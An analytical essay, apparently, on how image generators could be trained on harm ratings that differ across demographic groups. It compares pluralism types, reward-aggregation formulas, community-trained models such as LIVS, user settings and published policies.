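| 100 examples with the person's own ratings | 19.6 |

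The value profile improved predictions less than half as much as the person's own examples did, so the written summary must have left out useful information. Some of that information may have nothing to do with values. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which simply adjusting a toxicity model's scores up or down for each rater made its predictions much more accurate. A person's examples show how strict they are and whether they favour the ends of the scale, which a description of their values may not mention.

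Li and colleagues did not compare value profiles with learned embeddings, so their results don't show which works better. Both methods need ratings from the person first. A value profile can also be as sensitive as a demographic record, because it may describe someone's religious or political beliefs.

A new rater may need to label fewer than 100 items. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites work by Kanclerz and others in which a few of a person's ratings of highly controversial texts were enough to predict their answers much better than a general model could. A developer could try this with images by asking each new rater to label a few that divided earlier raters.

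## Reward targets that keep several judgments

Even if a developer could predict how harmful each group would find any picture, they would still have to decide what an image generator should do when the groups disagree. The generator could avoid the picture, produce it only for some users, or offer it alongside other pictures.

### Three forms of pluralism, applied to pictures

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three ways for a model to reflect differing views. They wrote mainly about language models but expect the definitions to apply to images too.

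In Overton pluralism, a model gives every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if many people would agree with it, or if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive. Developers may exclude some answers for safety. An image generator could return a varied set of pictures, so the prompt about people in Peshawar could produce the market and the carved woodwork as well as the dusty street. Variety helps with stereotypes, which often lie in what a model draws repeatedly, but it doesn't help with gore, because a gory picture is no less upsetting when it appears with mild ones.

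In steerable pluralism, a model follows a specified perspective. For pictures, this could be a setting chosen by the user or applied to a region, such as one that allows nudity but blocks gore. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can hide differences among the people they describe. For example, a "Nigeria" setting might block every picture of a cat's eye, even for Nigerians who don't object to such pictures.

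In distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 80% of people would reject a picture and 20% would accept it, the generator would produce it for 20% of requests. That makes it a poor safety filter, because a user who repeated the request ten times would have an 89% chance of seeing the picture at least once. Sorensen and colleagues advise against it where a model's behavior needs tight control. Distributional pluralism makes more sense for choosing among acceptable pictures, for example when deciding how often a generated wedding looks modern or traditional.

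A model can also match a whole population while being wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two equally large groups. In a version for safety labels, 80% of one group and 20% of the other would call a picture unsafe. A model that swaps these figures gets the overall share of 50% right but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Anyone who claims that a generator reflects people's views therefore needs to specify which people.

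### Three rewards from the same scores

Let $h_g(x)$ be the average harm score that group $g$ gives picture $x$, from 0 to 4 as in DIVE. A developer could turn these scores into a reward in at least three ways:

$$R_{\text{mean}}(x) = -\sum_g w_g\,h_g(x)$$

$$R_{\text{worst}}(x) = -\max_g h_g(x)$$

$$\mathbf{R}(x) = \left(-h_1(x),\,-h_2(x),\,\ldots,\,-h_G(x)\right)$$

The first is a weighted mean, where the weights $w_g$ add up to 1. The second uses only the score of the worst-off group, the one that finds the picture most harmful. The third is a vector, which keeps a separate reward for each of the $G$ groups. Suppose three groups score two pictures that fit the same prompt:

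| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Equal-weight mean | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.33 | 3.0 |
| Image B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.5 |

With equal weights, image A gets the higher reward (−1.33 against −1.50), so training would push the generator towards an image that group 3 finds very harmful. Under the worst-off rule, image B gets the higher reward (−1.5 against −3.0), although groups 1 and 2 both find it more harmful than A.

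Image B also wins under the weighted mean if group 3's weight is above 40%. A small minority would rarely get that much weight if the weights were based on population.

Wu and colleagues compared group weights for predicting national survey answers. Equal weights gave more accurate predictions overall than population weights, but only slightly more accurate ones than weights that favoured small groups. One reason is that the predictions for the largest groups had the largest errors. This finding concerns accuracy, so it doesn't show which weights would be fair in a reward.

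A developer can also choose a rule between the mean and the worst-off rule. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for combining people's benefits, which works here if $u_g = 4 - h_g$ measures how acceptable a picture is to group $g$:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_g u_g^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

The formula gives the ordinary mean when $\alpha$ is 0 and the geometric mean when $\alpha$ is 1. As $\alpha$ increases, the least satisfied groups count for more, until only the worst-off group matters. Image B ranks above image A once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.5, so even a mild concern for equality favours image B.

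All these rules assume that a score of 3 means the same thing in every group. Mishra and colleagues found that groups use the scale differently, so group 3 might just give high scores more readily.

The vector keeps the groups' scores separate, so neither picture beats the other, since A is better for two groups and B for one. A third picture with scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 1.4 would beat both, because no group finds it worse than A or B and at least one finds it better. Economists call switching to such a picture a Pareto improvement. But such a picture may not exist for every prompt, and generators are usually trained on a single number. The developer must eventually choose weights, or train a generator that takes the weights as an input so that someone else can choose them.

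### The cost of protecting the worst-off group

The worst-off rule works badly with many small groups. Suppose a picture is harmless, but 5% of people in every group would score it 3 or 4, either by mistake or for personal reasons. If each group has one rater, the chance that at least one group scores the picture that high is:

| Number of groups | Chance of a score of 3 or 4 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14% |
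| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 100 | 99% |

DIVE has 30 groups with about one rater each per picture, so a filter that applied this rule to the raw ratings would block most harmless pictures of this kind. If each group had five raters and their middle score were used as the group's score, the chance of blocking such a picture would fall to about 3% for 30 groups. But that would take 150 ratings per picture, nearly five times as many as DIVE has.

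A trained model's predictions are less noisy than single ratings, but taking the maximum across groups still tends to select the group whose harm the model has overestimated most. The developer could pull each small group's score towards the overall average unless many ratings support the difference. This would remove many false alarms but also weaken a small group's real objection.

Better data wouldn't solve the whole problem, because with enough groups, at least one will sincerely object to almost anything. Participants in PLACES, for example, reported pictures of broken mirrors and fishermen at work. A generator that avoided all such pictures would be of little use.

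### What researchers have built

No published study seems to train an image generator or filter on harm ratings that include the raters' demographics. Rastogi and colleagues offer DIVE as training data for steering generators, but they didn't train one. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) addresses a related subject, how communities prefer to be represented in generated images.

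Much current safety training uses automatic labels. *ShieldCLIP* (2026), which aims to improve the safety of models that connect text and images, used a language model from Meta to classify each caption as "safe" or "unsafe". A single label from one model can't show whether groups of people would disagree.

Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) came closer in *LIVS*, which trained a generator on a local community's judgments. They worked for two years with 30 community organisations in Montreal to find out what residents want from public spaces. Workshops produced 634 ideas, which participants reduced to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. "Safety" here means that the place shown, such as a well-lit path, is free from crime, hazards and harassment, not that the picture itself is harmless. LIVS therefore can't show how to train a generator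 on ratings like DIVE's.

Eighteen people compared pairs of generated pictures. For each pair, they saw three of the six criteria and moved a slider towards the better picture, or left it in the middle. The dataset has 37,710 comparisons of 13,462 pictures. The researchers used it to retrain Stable Diffusion XL, an image model, with direct preference optimization (DPO). This method makes the model more likely to generate the preferred picture in each pair and less likely to generate the other, without a separate reward model.

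Residents then compared pictures from the original and retrained models:

| Judgment | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model better | 700 | 33% |
| Original model better | 300 | 14% |
| Neutral | 1,100 | 52% |

(The LIVS paper gives a total of 2,200, but its counts add up to 2,100, which is also the total in Mushkani (2026), *The urban right to AI*, his doctoral thesis.)

When residents had a preference, they chose the retrained model 70% of the time. Retraining helped most with comfort and invitingness, which had the most training data. The retrained model produced clearer walkways and more seating, but it did not reliably include the ramps or tactile paving that some disabled people need.

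The neutral judgments are harder to interpret. A resident may have liked two different pictures equally or seen no relevant difference between them. Neutral answers were more common for prompts written by a language model than for prompts written by people, which suggests that some pairs were too similar to choose between. Mushkani argues that cities should treat neutral answers as a sign that a question needs public discussion, rather than force them into a training target. That seems reasonable when residents have mixed feelings, but not when two pictures of a park look alike.

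The results also come from a small group with a stake in the project. Two participants joined after the workshops where the criteria were set. They rated the two models about equally, while most of the others favoured the retrained one. Helping to define the criteria may have taught people to notice the changes.

LIVS records several judgments, but its training target combines them into one. If someone preferred the left picture for safety and comfort but the right one for inclusivity, the researchers took a majority vote of the three criteria and trained on "left". They ignored neutral answers and trained one model for everyone. LIVS shows that a community's preferences can change an image generator, but it doesn't test any way of handling disagreement between groups.

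*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) is closer to steerable pluralism. It gives an image generator an added component that takes a user's profile as input and makes the generator more permissive or restrictive to match. The 1,000 profiles are simulated, so the experiments can show that the generator follows a profile, but not that a profile describes what any real person would find harmful.

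### Several reward models at once

A developer can also train a set of reward models that disagree with each other about as often as people do. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call such a set pairwise calibrated if it matches raters' preferences for every pair of outputs. If model $j$ has weight $\alpha_j$ and gives output $y$ the score $r_j(y)$, the condition is

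$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\left[r_j(y_1) > r_j(y_2)\right] = \text{share of raters who prefer } y_1$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if model $j$ scores $y_1$ higher and 0 otherwise. Suppose four reward models have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and 70% of raters prefer picture A to picture B. The set matches the raters' split if the first two models, whose weights sum to 0.7, score A higher and the other two score B higher. The models may group differently on another pair.

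An exact match is hard to compute, so Halpern and colleagues build the set one model at a time. The first learns from the share of raters who preferred each output, and each later model learns from the remaining errors. They prove that reaching an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ takes at most a fixed multiple of $1/\varepsilon$ models, regardless of the number of raters.

The tests of the method used four text datasets, one of which had scores from software in place of human ratings. Sets of two to four models often matched the raters better than any single model that always gave the majority's answer, and adding more than about six helped little. This comparison favours the sets, because a majority-answer model can't represent a 70–30 split. A single model trained on soft labels can, and the experiment doesn't rule out that it would match the raters as well as a set does. But a soft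 label gives a generator only one score to increase. Each model in a set ranks all the outputs in its own way and can be used to train a separate generator, which makes all three forms of pluralism possible.

The method doesn't use raters' identities. This protects their privacy and avoids sorting them into fixed groups, but it also makes the models hard to interpret. Suppose half the raters object to picture A and half object to picture B. The same people may have objected to both, or one half may have objected only to A and the other half only to B. The share of raters objecting to each picture is the same in both cases, so the method can't distinguish them. A reward model in the set can't be assumed to represent Black raters, for example, even if its scores often match their judgments.

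Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove the models that disagree most with the population with little loss of accuracy. This would remove views that most people reject, but it might also remove the only model that had learned to recognise a local insult. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a shared standard may be reasonable for safety, and that a neutral answer or a refusal is often better on highly contested issues. DIVE's results suggest that a shared standard works less well for bias than for obvious gore.

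Other recent work on text involves similar trade-offs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small language model to give several viewpoints in one answer. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) examines models trained on the most common survey answer in each group, a target that discards disagreement within the group. These models were trained only on questions whose most common answer differed between groups.

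### Extra weight for the people in the picture

None of these methods determines whose judgment should count. One proposal is to give extra weight to raters from the group a picture depicts. The argument is that they often know something other raters don't, as the Pakistani participant did about Peshawar, and that they bear more of the harm, as Indians do when strangers ask them about slums. Sorensen and colleagues allow for such weighting, suggesting that online communities could build juries to amplify the voices of users who face extra harassment.

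In the earlier example, suppose the depicted group gets half the total weight and the other two get a quarter each. The better choice then depends on which group is shown. If it is group 3, image A's average harm is 1.75 and image B, at 1.5, is better. If it is group 1, image A's average harm is 1.13 and A is better.

The premise about knowledge holds only for some people and some harms. An upper-caste Indian may overlook an insult to Dalits, and nobody needs inside knowledge to recognise a severed hand. The premise about harm is also too simple, because the people a picture insults may not appear in it. The skunk meme, for example, attacks a religious group through its caption. A better rule would give extra weight to the judgments of the people a picture targets, mainly for stereotypes and hate.

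A group could use its extra weight to suppress satire of its leaders or accurate pictures of crimes by its members. This is a serious risk under the worst-off rule, which gives every group a veto. The risk is smaller with a weighted mean, because other groups can still outvote the depicted group.

Giving Black raters' labels extra weight won't always make a filter stricter either, since only Black raters labelled DIVE's n-word picture safe. Anyone who defers to Black raters only when they object must have a reason other than those raters' knowledge.

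### Letting users choose

An adult who asks for a picture and looks at it alone is the main person affected, and probably knows better than a panel what will upset them. If so, the user should choose what to see. A setting would let one person in Kano avoid the image of the cat's eye while a vet nearby could still see it. This argument works well for gore, bad omens and much nudity.

User choice works less well when the picture affects someone else. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague may be comfortable with it, and a stereotype can spread far beyond the person who requested it. DIVE's two questions suggest that a user's setting could govern harm to that user, while harm to others would need a different rule. On average, respondents in the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues wanted to criminalise making fake sexual images as well as sharing them, whereas supporters of user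 choice might say that the law should punish sharing and leave private pictures alone.

A regional setting gives users much less choice. If most people in a country object to pictures of two men holding hands, the setting would impose their view on gay users there.

Settings are also useful only if they change how the model behaves. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven reward models for text and found no evidence that prompts could steer them away from their social biases. The models differed in how closely they matched people's opinions overall, but they tended to favour the same groups. *Personalized Safety Alignment* reports better instruction-following with a trained component than with prompts, so training may make settings work even if prompting does not. Many users will probably never open the settings menu, though, so what they see will depend on the developer's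 default.

### A published policy

A picture can harm people who never use the generator, so users' settings can't protect them. Those people can challenge a rule more easily if they can read it. Together, these points support a published policy that applies to everyone, at least for harm to others.

The main objection is that a policy reflects the people who write it. DIVE's policy raters passed most of the bias pairs, and publishing their rules wouldn't have helped them recognise more stereotypes. A majority vote from a broad pool of raters would at least have included people outside the company.

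A fixed policy may also become outdated. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates people whose AI assistants learn their values and influence them in return. When social conditions changed, assistants tied too strongly to a person's old values slowed that person's adaptation, an effect the paper calls value lock-in. This is only a loose analogy for an image policy, because the result concerns personal assistants and comes from a mathematical model that assumes people do better when their values fit their surroundings.

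Defenders of a policy can answer both objections by changing how people write and revise it. In his thesis, Mushkani proposes that residents negotiate public standards, with a right to challenge them and regular reviews. In his small Montreal studies of street images, discussion brought people closer to agreement on some criteria but did not resolve other disagreements. Some people would still disagree with a negotiated policy, but they would know the rule and where to complain.

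The alternatives need a policy too, because someone has to choose the groups and weights in a reward formula, or the default in a settings menu. Leaving these choices unpublished only makes them harder to dispute, which seems to me the best argument for a published policy.

### Harms that no group's tolerance should permit

In a weighted mean, enough tolerant ratings can outweigh any objection, which shouldn't happen for some pictures. A fake sexual image of a real woman who hasn't consented wrongs her even if every rater in every group gives it a score of 0. The same is true of a sexual image of a child, who can't consent. These wrongs don't depend on how viewers feel, so a developer should exclude such pictures before calculating any reward. Sorensen and colleagues leave room for this kind of restriction in their definition of a reasonable answer.

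People may add whatever they dislike to the list. One possible test is whether someone can explain who is wronged, and how, without mentioning offense. A fake nude of a colleague passes this test, but a picture of sandals in a temple or of two men holding hands does not, so the developer would have to handle pictures like these through weights or settings.

This test may be too narrow for hate. A generated poster calling for attacks on a minority can still pass even if it shows no real person, because it could endanger thousands of people whether or not it offends anyone. A meme that only hints at violence is harder to classify, because raters who know the reference may see a threat where others see a joke. A developer who wants to put such memes on the list has to decide whose reading to trust.
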